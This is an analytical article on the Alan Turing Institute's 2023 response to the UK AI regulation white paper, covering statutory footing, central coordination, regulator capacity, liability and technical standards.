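# The Alan Turing Institute's response to the UK AI regulation white paper

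## The white paper and the Institute that responded to it

On 29 March 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It was a white paper, a document in which British ministers set out policy, often before they legislate. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, responded to the accompanying consultation that year. It broadly welcomed the plan but asked for changes on matters that ministers had left open: how the centre of government would coordinate regulators, where regulators would find expertise, and whether and when the plan would gain legal force.

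### What the white paper proposed

*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) traces the white paper's basic idea to 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate and that sector regulators knew their own fields best. A policy paper of July 2022 kept that position and added a set of principles without legal force and a small layer of coordination. More than 130 organisations and individuals commented on it. Most liked context-based regulation, but some doubted that anyone could enforce non-statutory principles, and many wanted stronger central coordination. The white paper kept the design but made cautious concessions on enforcement and coordination.

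Under the plan, regulators would focus on how AI is used rather than on the technology itself. Ministers declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or techniques, because a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) or the Financial Conduct Authority, would judge the risks in their own fields. The government rejected a new AI regulator because it said one would cause confusion and conflict with these bodies. It also chose not to define AI in law, and instead named two characteristics that make AI hard to regulate: adaptivity, because trained systems infer patterns that people often cannot easily see, and autonomy, because some systems make decisions without continuing human control.

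Regulators would work from five cross-sector principles, which build on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing risks throughout a system's life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when and why an AI system is in use, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
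- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight, with clear lines of responsibility from development to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge a harmful decision or outcome. The government added that its approach would create no new rights and no new routes to redress at this stage.

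To show how this would work, the government described a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants. The regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies would issue joint guidance on what the company should disclose, how it should check for bias and how applicants could complain. The company would follow the guidance, perhaps using technical standards, which are agreed and normally voluntary specifications for how to build, test or manage a product. But the regulators in this example act because the government supports and encourages them. At first, each regulator would decide for itself how to apply the principles.

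After an initial period, and when parliamentary time allowed, ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. This fairly modest duty would require a regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, but the regulator could still conclude that a particular principle required no action in its field. The main benefit would be a clearer mandate. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, and the government acknowledged in a note to the white paper that a regulator might face a legal challenge if it enforced a principle beyond its existing powers. The government set no date for the duty and said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

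The remaining part of the design was a set of central functions, meaning tasks for the centre of government. The white paper's detailed list has seven:

- monitoring and evaluating the whole framework, and advising ministers on changes to it;
- supporting coherent use of the principles, through guidance to regulators and by finding gaps in their remits, powers or capabilities;
- assessing risks across sectors, with a register of AI risks for the whole economy;
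- supporting innovators, including through "sandboxes", in which firms develop or try out products with regulators' help;
- education and awareness for businesses and the public;
- horizon scanning for new trends in AI;
- keeping the UK framework compatible with those of other countries.

The executive summary lists only six functions and does not list coherence separately, which is odd because many respondents had asked for it in 2022. Government would carry out the functions itself at first and later consider whether an independent body might do so better. It did not think that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which four large regulators already worked together, could simply take them over, because the forum was not set up for that purpose. Roberts and colleagues thought the functions promising in principle but found little information about their resources or structure.

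Foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, fitted this scheme badly. The government acknowledged that large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall squarely within any one regulator's remit. But it judged specific regulation premature and left the subject to its monitoring and risk functions.

### The consultation

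The consultation ran for twelve weeks, until 21 June 2023. It had 22 numbered questions and ten more on legal responsibility along the AI supply chain, foundation models and sandboxes. The numbered questions covered the principles, the possible duty, the central functions, monitoring of the framework, regulators' capabilities and non-regulatory tools such as technical standards. In several questions, respondents could propose alternatives. They could say, for example, whether another statutory measure would be more effective than the duty, or whether any existing organisation should take on a central function.

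Some questions were worded differently in the body of the white paper and its annex, and the government corrected the annex only on 4 July, after the consultation had closed. The first question in the annex was originally whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "adequately ensure" transparency, and in the corrected version it was whether this would improve transparency. Someone could reasonably answer no to the original and yes to the corrected version, so any tally of the answers should be interpreted with some care.

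The UK government received 409 responses and spoke to 364 people in round tables, workshops and meetings, according to its consultation page, *AI regulation* (2023). It had planned to reply within six months of the white paper, but replied on 6 February 2024, more than ten months after publishing it.

### The Institute and the record of its submission

The Alan Turing Institute is an independent charity with its registered office at the British Library in London. Its public policy programme advises government and does research for it, but the Institute is not a regulator or a government department.

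The record of the Institute's submission consists of two later sources in which the Institute referred back to its views on the white paper. Both come from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, so they discuss the white paper in relation to those models.

The fuller of the two is the written evidence that the Alan Turing Institute gave the committee in September 2023. In it, the Institute expressly linked one request to its consultation response. It asked the government to clarify liability for harms from AI systems that pass through many hands, and called for international coordination on the question. Elsewhere the Institute wrote that it was echoing its recommendations on the white paper, which were to set out a clear plan for central coordination, build shared expertise, and prioritise putting the principles on a statutory footing.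 These very probably appeared in the submission too, but the wording is not conclusive. The Institute also quoted an "original response" that praised the sectoral approach as crucial to effective regulation. The link beside that quotation leads to the Institute's news item welcoming the white paper's publication, so the praise may come from there and not from the submission.

Other parts of the September evidence are weaker guides to the Institute's earlier response. The Institute explained its reasons with particular reference to language models, and may have argued differently in the summer. It also asked for sandboxes suited to language models and raised deliberate misuse and environmental harm, but it did not attribute any of these points to its earlier response, so they show only what it thought by September.

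The second source is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), a transcript of a hearing on 17 October. Florian Ostmann, the Institute's head of AI governance and regulatory innovation, confirmed that the Institute had responded in writing and had "broadly welcomed" the government's approach. He also said that the need for money came out very strongly at a round table the Institute had held with regulators as part of the consultation. The transcript is good evidence of the Institute's overall verdict and of how it gathered views. However, Ostmann did not go through the submission point by point, and much of what he said answered the peers' questions about language models.

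### How close the Institute stood to the policy

While the consultation was still open, Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023) compared the first reactions to the white paper in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*. The Public Law Project, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society had criticised its lack of ambition to varying degrees. He was not surprised that the Alan Turing Institute and other think tanks with close ties to the policy's development had been more positive.

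The Institute had several links to the white paper. When the UK government wrote in it that "our research" had found uneven capability among regulators, the only work it named in the note was the Institute's 2022 report on regulators' capacity to deal with AI. The government also relied on the AI Standards Hub to promote technical standards and counted the Hub among its own initiatives, although, according to a note, the Institute leads it with government support and in partnership with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. It used guidance on explaining AI decisions, which the Institute had written with the Information Commissioner's Office, as a case study. Some people also held roles on both sides. Neil Lawrence, a senior AI fellow at the Institute, was also interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and a member of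 the AI Council, which had advised ministers on AI governance. While in those roles, he wrote a letter strongly supporting the white paper's vision, though it did not represent the Institute's position. In February 2024, however, Institute staff writing for the AI Standards Hub described the Institute's work as "shaping the white paper approach".

The Institute was commenting on a plan that drew on its own research and gave a role to a body it led, though this does not show that it wrote the policy. It arguably also had an interest in some of the answers, since the consultation included questions about pooled AI expertise for regulators and about organisations that might take on central functions.

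It is harder to say whether this closeness softened the Institute's judgement. Sanchez-Graells was describing early public statements, not the Institute's submission, which he had not seen. His remark is only partly consistent with the changes the Institute is known to have requested. The Institute disagreed with one of the white paper's main choices, which was to wait before legislating and perhaps never to do so. It wanted a statutory footing to be a priority. It agreed with the government's other main choice, to work through existing regulators.

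Sanchez-Graells and four colleagues also responded to the white paper. In *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues (2023) objected that the minimal legislation proposed would not equip regulators to enforce the principles, that regulation would be fragmented, and that the plan had no adequate answer to the lack of digital skills. The Institute asked for a statutory footing, coordination and shared expertise to address much the same weaknesses. But Charlesworth and colleagues challenged the model as a whole, while the Institute thought it sound in principle, though incomplete.

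Sympathy for the model extended beyond bodies with a stake in it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the critics on Sanchez-Graells's list, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that regulating AI close to the point of use had a lot of advantages. But he objected that this required well-resourced regulators with adequate powers and no gaps between them, and that the UK did not yet have them. Ostmann agreed at the same hearing that the approach needed demanding conditions to succeed.

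Two of the Institute's staff, Alexander Babuta and Christopher Thomas, criticised the policy in public despite the Institute's links to government. They co-wrote the six-author article by Roberts and colleagues, which came out on 26 May 2023, almost four weeks before the consultation closed. The article does not state an Institute position. Roberts and colleagues support the sector-led approach but argue that the government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation by weakening checks would make AI governance in the UK less effective and harder to defend ethically.

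## Existing regulators, legal duties and central coordination

### Why the Institute backed existing regulators

When Florian Ostmann appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023, a peer asked him whether sector regulators would handle language models better than a single AI regulator for the whole economy. Ostmann saw the choice in the white paper as one between using existing regulators and setting up a new one. He thought the peer's contrast was wrong because some existing regulators, such as the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already work across sectors.

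He favoured existing regulators partly because risks depend on context. A language model that writes poetry poses different risks from one that recommends medical treatment, and a regulator that knows medicine may be best placed to design rules for medical uses. He also pointed out that much existing law applies to AI even though nobody wrote it with AI in mind. The UK government had noted in the white paper that discrimination by an AI system may breach the Equality Act 2010, that data protection law requires organisations to process personal data fairly, and that product safety law covers some goods with AI built in. But it conceded that consumer law might not protect people well enough when they buy AI-based services.

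The argument from context supports judging AI use by use, but it doesn't quite show that existing regulators should do the judging. A new AI regulator could consider context too, so the case for existing ones has to rest on their expertise and on the trouble a new body might cause by contradicting them. In its response, the University of Aberdeen (2023) instead suggested a central AI authority, which it thought would apply the principles more consistently and with more specialist knowledge. The disagreement is largely about whether existing regulators could learn about AI more easily than an AI regulator could learn about fields such as medicine.

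Language models make it harder to rely on existing regulators because the same model is used in many sectors. The Alan Turing Institute acknowledged in its September 2023 evidence that nobody could predict the risk of every use, and that some risks might fall between regulators or under several of them. According to Ostmann, many UK rules specify the outcome a consumer should get and leave the technology to the company, so regulators who enforce them may not understand how a model works or be able to find out how its developer built it. The Institute still preferred existing regulators, but it wanted the government to add to this approach. In a comment to the Science Media Centre after the government replied in February 2024, Cosmina Dorobantu, co-director of the Institute's public policy programme, again welcomed the use of regulators' expertise.

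### A legal basis for the principles

The Institute argued for putting the five principles on a statutory footing early because regulators have different mandates and powers. If the principles had no legal force, it said, each regulator would interpret them in light of its own mandate. A company whose model falls under several regulators might then get contradictory or incomplete guidance. Some companies would look for the least demanding regulatory route, which the Institute called arbitrage, and conflicting rules might discourage others from innovating.

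Regulators' powers differ widely. Ostmann told the Lords committee that only some can write their own rules, that some have little power to demand information, and that some have to go to court to enforce anything, which slows them down.

Sulabh Soral, chief AI officer at the consultancy Deloitte, supported the white paper but reported a similar worry among his colleagues. On 13 June 2023, he told the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, that the bodies that might coordinate AI regulation had different charters and performance targets. He said they would not coordinate it without a statutory obligation. The Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) covers the meeting.

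However, a duty to have due regard to the principles would not make two regulators interpret fairness in the same way, or let a regulator inspect a model that it did not already have the power to inspect. The Institute wanted a statutory footing to give regulators "the appropriate powers and mandates", which seems to go further than the duty ministers had in mind, but it did not specify what the law should contain. The Institute's own account of the problem implies that consistency would have to come mainly from central coordination.

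The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023) that a regulator could satisfy a bare duty to "have regard" to the principles by simply stating that it had considered them. The institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set indicators, and asked the government to explore a common set of powers for all of them. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, later told the peers that some regulators privately doubted whether the duty would affect their decisions.

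At the June meeting, David Leslie, the Alan Turing Institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, objected that the government treated all five principles alike when their legal foundations differ. This was his own view, and nothing shows that the submission contained it. Regulators can already enforce fairness through the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, and safety through many other statutes, but he thought transparency, accountability and redress had no comparable basis. He probably overstated this, since data protection law includes some transparency rights. Still, if he is broadly right, a general duty would achieve least for the principles with the weakest legal basis, because a regulator told to consider transparency would often have no law to enforce. He wanted "targeted and well-informed" legislation instead.

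The government replied that it should learn from experience before legislating. AI was changing quickly, and the government feared that rigid new requirements on businesses would hold back innovation and slow its own response to later advances. Meanwhile, regulators could fit the principles to their own fields and weigh the risks of using AI against the benefits lost by not using it, which can be large in healthcare or heavy industry. If the voluntary arrangement failed, ministers could introduce the duty with evidence of what had gone wrong.

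This is a good argument against detailed rules for companies, but a weaker one against the duty itself, which ministers had designed to leave room for judgement and which would bind only regulators. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The Institute expected inconsistency from the start because regulators' mandates already differed, while the government wanted to see whether it appeared. Waiting does little harm if regulators can easily change course later, but more if companies have by then built their products around conflicting guidance. In February 2024 ministers chose to continue without new legislation for the time being, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024).

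Roger Taylor, an adviser to the consultancy Accenture, warned the June meeting that a regulator with a new duty and too little money would do the job badly. Responsible companies, he said, would then withdraw because of the uncertainty and leave the market to less responsible ones. This objection is separate from the concern about flexibility, and it also applies to the Institute's request unless funding comes with the duty.

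### What the centre would need

The Institute wrote in September that it had used its feedback on the white paper to discuss the need for coordination across sectors. This makes its request for central coordination easier to trace to its response than the request for a statutory footing. The Institute had also responded to the July 2022 policy paper, and was pleased that ministers had since recognised the need for a central function. In 2023 it complained that ministers had listed the function's tasks without explaining how it would carry them out.

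The Alan Turing Institute wanted to know what powers the central function would have and how it would work with regulators. The Institute said the function's staff would need access to a range of experts, because assessing risks across the economy is complex. They would also need enough independence to avoid a conflict of interest, since part of their job would be to judge whether the regulatory approach was working. The function would also need the authority to resolve conflicts and uncertainties between regulators.

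Ostmann told the committee that someone has to list the risks and check whether each falls within an existing regulator's remit. Otherwise, he said, two regulators may pursue the same problem while another problem goes unaddressed because each regulator assumes someone else is handling it. He added that the Institute had learned from consulting regulators that they find it very difficult to share information with one another, including the results of investigations. He thought legislation could fix that relatively easily.

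Regulators had their own reasons to want help with coordination, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, or DRCF (2023), welcomed the government's recognition that they would need to work closely together on the principles. Ministers had described the central functions as support that would not replace regulators' work. Authority to settle disputes would go well beyond that, because it would give a central team power over regulators such as the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority when they disagreed.

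The centre's independence would matter more if it could overrule regulators. Charlesworth and colleagues, the Bristol law academics, already feared that a centre dominated by government would erode regulators' independence, especially if it judged the framework by how well it served innovation. The Institute asked for a function that was "appropriately independent" but did not say what legal form this should take.

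techUK, a trade association with about 1,000 technology companies as members, had a clearer answer. Its representative Katherine Holden told the Lords committee that techUK supported regulation by sector, because regulators know their own rules and can see where AI exposes gaps in them. But its members wanted the central function to be independent of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament. A general election was approaching, and companies wanted a body that would carry on with the work whoever won. Its most urgent tasks, in her view, were to help regulators put the principles into practice and to give them a common way of deciding which uses of AI were high-risk.

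Holden accepted that an independent statutory body would take more money and parliamentary time. The government could set up a team inside a department immediately and consider independence later, as it planned to do. Whether that plan was sensible depends on which of the team's jobs mattered most in the first few years. Civil servants can produce guidance and a list of risks, but they are badly placed to report that their own minister's policy is failing. Ostmann told the peers that regulators had raised the need for independence very strongly in interviews for the Institute's earlier research, so the demand did not come from industry alone.

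### Liability along the supply chain

In its consultation response, the Institute asked for clearer liability rules for long supply chains. One company may train a foundation model, a second adapt it, a third build a product on it and a fourth use the product. The Institute called this a problem of "many hands". A company that adapts a model can introduce risks that the model's developer never anticipated, and if nobody knows who is responsible, the companies involved may not be equipped to spot a harm or deal with it. The government had recognised the problem in its own hypothetical case, in which an automated triage system gives a patient wrong medical advice and unclear liability affects the patient's ability to get redress.

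Making the rules on liability clear would not settle who should pay, since a clear rule could still put the whole burden on the hospital that bought the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute had a similar concern that if companies settle liability by contract, large suppliers may push the risk onto smaller firms at the end of the supply chain. It thought this would be especially bad for the UK, whose strengths in AI lie more in products and services than in building the underlying models. It wanted the law to give companies an incentive to reduce the risks they are best able to reduce.

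Leslie went further in his June evidence. He criticised the government for treating the private sector as a single block, without distinguishing large technology companies from the small firms that depend on them. He also suggested making the producers of large base models legally responsible for the models' outputs and impacts. The difficulty, which follows from the Institute's own point about adaptation, is that a developer cannot foresee everything others will do with its model. Dividing responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm would avoid that problem, but courts would find such a rule harder to apply.

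In September the Institute added that regulation should also protect against deliberate misuse, because rules that allocate responsibility after a harm will do little to deter people who already expect to go to prison if caught. It asked for sandboxes in which regulators from several sectors would work together on language models. It also wanted regulation to encourage environmental sustainability, which ministers had expressly excluded from the white paper's framework. It criticised the government for intervening only once a model is in use, when it is late to correct faults such as poor data labelling.

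### An illustration: one model, three users

A hypothetical case shows how these requests fit together. An overseas developer supplies the same language model to a British bank, a hospital and a large employer. The bank uses it to assess loan applications, the hospital to sort patients by urgency, and the employer to rank job applicants. The model underrates people who write in imperfect English.

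The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank, which must meet the authority's rules even if it bought the model from someone else. A customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. But as Ostmann explained to the peers, the authority can often regulate companies that use AI but not those that develop it, and the bank may be unable to find out how the developer trained the model.

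The hospital's system may count as a medical device, in which case the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can go back up the supply chain to the developer. Birtwistle pointed out that the agency can require a model not to discriminate when it is part of a medical device, but not when it is used for other purposes. The developer could therefore fix the hospital's version and leave the other two unchanged.

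The employer has no dedicated regulator. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforce data protection and equality law across the economy, with limited resources. The regulator for employment agencies also took part in the white paper's recruitment example, but an employer that sifts its own applicants is not an agency. A rejected applicant may never learn about the flaw, and would probably have to bring a legal claim to do anything about it.

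The law firm AWO found a similar unevenness when it analysed comparable cases for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Where a lender used biometric data to assess mortgage applications, AWO rated the chance that a regulator would prevent harm as medium and thought it practical for people to get redress. Where an employer used AI to manage shifts, it thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent harm and that it was impractical for individuals to enforce the law themselves. AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill that was then pending.

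A statutory duty would require each regulator in the invented case to consider fairness. With a working central function, someone might notice that the three sets of complaints had one cause and decide who should approach the developer. Under clear liability rules, the bank, the hospital and the employer would know whether they could recover any compensation they paid. But the employer would still have no regulator, and unless someone had legal power over the developer, nobody could make it correct the model for all three.

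### Whether the model could work

This was close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's main objection, that the UK did not yet have the regulators this approach needed. It listed recruitment, benefits administration, retail, and parts of education and policing as areas with patchy regulation or none. It suggested that the government extend existing regulators' remits or create a "backstop" regulator, and consider an AI ombudsman to help people with complaints. It also thought time was short, because companies were already building foundation models into everyday products while the framework was at least a year away.

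The two institutes disagreed more about how much had to change than about what was wrong. A legal duty and strong central coordination might be enough if the gaps are mostly overlaps and misunderstandings between regulators, but not if whole areas have no regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute had the stronger argument, at least for employment and central government, because those areas had no regulator to coordinate.

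techUK was more confident about regulators' powers. Holden told the Lords committee that many regulators could already oversee language models, and mentioned the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. She wanted a central review of the risks before anyone added new powers. Birtwistle replied that this was true of perhaps five or six regulators, mainly the digital ones, and that dozens of others had no such powers. Holden herself put the total at more than 95. The ICO is among the best equipped of them, so its action against Snap is weak evidence about the rest.

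A survey of every regulator's powers could largely settle that dispute, but Charlesworth and colleagues objected that the government had not carried one out. Without it, they argued, nobody could properly judge whether the approach would work. They also noted that ministers were relying on existing law while preparing to change it. The data protection bill, for example, would have relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions. Existing law may well cover AI, but the government was loosening some of it, which weakens one of Ostmann's two reasons for using existing regulators.

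The Bristol academics concluded that the government had not described a workable model, and that its principles were too vague for regulators to turn into enforceable requirements. They differed from the Institute mainly in how they interpreted the omissions. The Institute thought the plan was sound but incomplete and asked ministers to finish it, while the Bristol academics saw deregulation that put innovation first and treated public trust as a means of getting people to adopt AI. If that reading is right, a better central function would only help the government pursue the wrong aim.

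In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute mentioned that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute were already working on part of the missing evidence by mapping regulators' powers and identifying the gaps. This work suggests that they took the problem seriously. But the Alan Turing Institute had welcomed a system built on existing regulators before its own researchers had finished checking what those regulators could do.

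## Regulator capacity and technical standards

The Alan Turing Institute had not finished mapping regulators' powers, but it already had evidence about their skills and resources. Under the white paper, regulators would have to find the AI risks in their own fields, write guidance, enforce it and check whether it worked. In September 2023 the Institute warned that regulators, especially smaller ones, might struggle with these tasks because the government had allocated no new money. In supporting the plan, the Institute therefore assumed that regulators could do this work, though its own research gave it reason to doubt that.

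### The 2022 study of regulators

The Office for AI, a government unit that worked on AI policy, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's report *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie et al., 2022). Ostmann and Dorobantu were among its six authors, and a working group of regulators convened by the ICO commented throughout.

The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which summarised the report, they also wanted to build a survey tool to track how ready every UK regulator was for AI. They found that nobody had a complete list of UK regulators, so they compiled one. The list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates people who shoe horses. They then piloted the survey tool alongside the interviews.

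Regulators of every size reported significant gaps, and many were only starting to deal with AI. Aitken and colleagues sorted the gaps into three levels:

- Individuals: whether staff have the skills and attitudes to deal with AI, for example whether an inspector can question a company's claims about its software.
- Organisations: whether a regulator has the money, procedures and culture to use what its staff know.
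- Wider systems: whether the education system supplies enough skilled people, and whether regulators have good ways of working together.

A remedy at one level may fail because of problems at another. For example, training an inspector does little for a regulator if no procedure calls for the new skills, or if a technology company then hires the inspector. Interviewees said they found it hard to attract and keep skilled people.

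Gilbert + Tobin reported that organisational weaknesses came up most often. The researchers used the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to take in new knowledge about AI, spread it among staff and use it. Regulators largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership, which more money would not necessarily fix.

The study also looked at regulators' own use of AI. The Competition and Markets Authority had built tools to look for possible breaches of consumer law on digital platforms, but most regulators had little such capability. Interviewees thought that a strategy should cover both regulating AI and using it, since staff who use AI learn something about how to regulate it.

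Aitken and colleagues recommended a shared hub to train regulators' staff, build tools for them, map risks and gaps, and help regulators share experts. Regulators would join voluntarily, though with strong incentives, and the government would help fund the hub. Existing forums were useful but covered only some regulators and lacked secure funding. Interviewees unanimously opposed a single AI regulator. They also did not want a coordinating unit inside government, because it might threaten their independence, and preferred an independent research organisation. The government later assigned several of the hub's proposed tasks, such as mapping risks and scanning for new developments, to central functions inside government.

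The report said the hub should belong to a politically independent centre of excellence in AI with links to researchers around the world. The Institute fits that description well, so it had something to gain from the recommendation, though the recommendation may still have been right.

Interviews are a good way to identify the obstacles regulators face, and obstacles that bodies as different as these all describe are probably common. But interviews cannot show how many regulators have a particular gap, what it would cost to close, or whether it has harmed anyone. The interviewees also had their own interests. Most public bodies say they need more resources. Existing regulators might lose work to a new AI regulator, so their opposition to one is weak evidence against it. Their criticism of senior leadership is more convincing because it reflects badly on their own organisations.

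The study also came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which made general-purpose models a much more pressing problem for regulators. Thomas and Krook report in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean for UK AI* that, by February 2024, the Institute was turning the research into a self-assessment tool for regulators and adding a closer look at language models. Such a tool could cover many more regulators than interviews can, but it would rely on regulators to assess themselves.

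### Shared experts and money

In its white paper, the UK government accepted much of this assessment. It said that many regulators, though not all, had gaps in their technical knowledge of AI, their understanding of cases that fall under several sets of rules, and their information about how AI was changing markets. It suggested either a common pool of experts or more collaboration through forums such as the DRCF, and asked respondents whether a pooled team would be the most effective option.

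In September the Institute said that a pooled team from several disciplines could help fill the gaps. It contrasted smaller regulators with larger ones such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, which had been building expertise before the Online Safety Bill became law. The Institute linked "shared expertise" in general, but not this team, to its recommendations on the white paper. The consultation had asked about such a team, so the submission may well have supported one.

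The case for a shared pool of AI experts is that few regulators could afford a good AI team, and those that tried would be competing for the same people. But an expert on loan may know a lot about models and nothing about the regulator's field, such as fertility treatment. Someone at the regulator still has to recognise that a problem involves AI, ask for help and act on the answer. The 2022 interviews suggest that capacity is weakest at the level of the organisation. If so, a pool will help least where regulators need it most, unless they also build some expertise of their own. Holden, of techUK, similarly told the peers that individual regulators had to build capacity alongside the central function, and suggested finding people through secondments and rotating posts.

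The best evidence about funding from the consultation period is a round table where regulators stressed to the Institute that funding was important. Ostmann gave no figures and did not say which regulators had attended, according to the transcript of the October hearing (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). The round table still adds to the evidence from the 2022 interviews because these regulators were responding to an actual plan that gave them new work. It also makes it likely that the Institute's submission mentioned funding, though the Institute did not say that its September complaint about the lack of new money came from that submission.

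Few people at these hearings disputed that regulators needed more money. According to the Big Innovation Centre's record, Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the parliamentary group's June meeting that the government should release funds for regulators and the central function immediately. The amount needed was much less clear. When a peer asked for a figure in October, Holden accepted Birtwistle's comparison with regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines, which he said received tens of millions of pounds a year. The comparison is not an estimate of what the work would cost, but it helps explain why Thomas and Krook welcomed the government's later £10 million and also said regulators needed more.

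Large regulators have since made progress, at least in using AI themselves. *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the four DRCF members were moving generative AI from pilot projects into regular use in analysis, supervision and enforcement. These four were already among the best-equipped regulators in 2023, so their progress is weak evidence of how smaller regulators are doing.

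### Why money would not make regulators equal

Regulators also differ in their legal powers, as Ostmann told the Communications and Digital Committee, and more money would not change that. DRCF members, for example, are quite well placed to demand information from companies, but some other regulators are not.

Regulators need both legal powers and technical expertise. Funding helps them use the powers they have, but giving them new ones usually takes legislation. If two regulators had the same budget to hire engineers, but only one could order companies to hand over their test results, that regulator might know after a year which products were unsafe. Companies could refuse the other regulator's requests, leaving its engineers with little to examine, and if it did find a fault, it might still have to go to court to act on it. The power to demand technical documents also achieves nothing if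 nobody at the regulator can understand them.

The differences exist even within single organisations. Birtwistle described Ofcom as at least half a dozen regulators in one body, with specific powers in each field. The Competition and Markets Authority and the ICO can pursue both AI developers and the companies that use their models, but only on issues within their remits, such as data protection for the ICO.

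Ostmann suggested making information easier for everyone to get. Many companies use a language model through an interface that lets them send queries but not see how the developer built the model, so they may have little to show a regulator. He thought it would be very inefficient for every regulator to approach developers separately with its own list of questions. Regulators could instead agree on a common framework for gathering and sharing information. He also mentioned a proposal for a central register, to which developers would report their models' capabilities and any incidents. This could give weaker regulators information that they have no power to demand, though they would still have trouble acting on it.

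### What technical standards were meant to do

The white paper's principles are broad, and a company told to be fair may reasonably ask how. A technical standard can answer part of that question, for example by setting out how to look for bias in a system and reduce it. The government wanted regulators to identify suitable standards and encourage companies to adopt them, in three layers:

- General standards, on subjects such as risk management and quality, which several regulators would promote for all kinds of AI.
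- Standards on particular issues, such as bias or transparency. The Financial Conduct Authority could promote a bias standard for credit scoring, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could promote the same one for scoring job candidates.
- Standards for a single sector, to help companies meet specific legal requirements or performance measures.

Standards would also support "assurance", which means checking AI systems through audits, impact assessments and performance tests. Outside firms would do some of this work, and they need an agreed benchmark. Ostmann expected good standards and certification to save regulators much work, since regulators could rely on a certificate instead of examining every system themselves.

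But a regulator first has to know whether the standard behind the certificate is adequate. Ostmann acknowledged this, and it was partly why the Institute and its partners had set up the AI Standards Hub. He led the Institute's work on the Hub, which DSIT funds. The Hub is meant to help regulators identify which standards are relevant to their remits and judge how adequate they are. Its searchable catalogue listed 345 standards in September 2023. The Hub also tries to involve more people in writing standards. At round tables held before its launch, small companies and civil society groups said they lacked the time and money to take part and often did not know what standards bodies were working on.

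The Institute was pleased that ministers had recognised the Hub's central role in the white paper. It linked this recognition to comments on the "first draft", apparently the July 2022 policy paper, so its remark does not show what it said about the Hub in its 2023 submission.

In September the Institute also pointed out, again without attributing the point to the submission, that no standard yet dealt specifically with language models or other foundation models. Leslie had described the underlying problem in June, when he said in his own evidence to the parliamentary group that companies were sprinting while standards bodies and regulators moved at the pace of marathon runners. This was a serious weakness in the government's plan for foundation models, which proposed no specific rules and so relied heavily on standards and assurance.

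### The limits of voluntary standards

The white paper would not have required companies to follow these standards. Companies that want large customers to trust them may adopt one anyway, but regulators should worry most about companies that sell cheap, badly tested software, which have much less reason to do so. Standards about procedures are also limited because a company can follow a sensible procedure for managing risk and still sell a biased product.

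A voluntary standard is more useful where a law already applies. If equality law forbids a discriminatory outcome, a regulator can treat the use of a recognised bias test as evidence that a company took care, and can ask a company that skipped the test to explain why. Where few laws support a principle, as Leslie thought was true of transparency, the regulator can only recommend the standard. The legal duty the Institute wanted would not have changed this by itself, because it would have applied to regulators, not companies.

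The Institute seems to have recognised that voluntary measures had limits. In September it listed mandatory audits and impact assessments among the options for language models, and suggested that developers could be required to prove that their systems met certain requirements. This would move some of the cost from taxpayers to developers, but an outside body would still need the expertise and powers to check the proof, so the shortage of regulatory capacity would remain a problem. Technical standards probably have the same limits and advantages as voluntary safety protocols for large models, which the Institute described as insufficient on their own but quicker than regulation and a possible basis for it.

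### Divergence between the UK and the EU

British companies that sell in the EU would also have to comply with its AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. The Institute thought the two systems were likely to diverge, and could not tell whether ministers had assessed what this would cost companies. Its concern was partly about standards. In EU product law, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard can generally presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, and "designated" standards have a similar effect in British law. The UK would have to decide whether to designate the standards that the EU adopted for AI.

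A small British company might sell recruitment software in both the UK and the EU. If meeting the EU's requirements also satisfies British regulators, the company will probably build one product to EU rules and ignore any extra freedom the UK offers. If British regulators expect a different bias test, it must run both tests and keep two sets of records. The Institute warned that small and medium-sized businesses would find such double compliance particularly hard, and that a very permissive British approach could also make it harder for British companies to take part in global markets.

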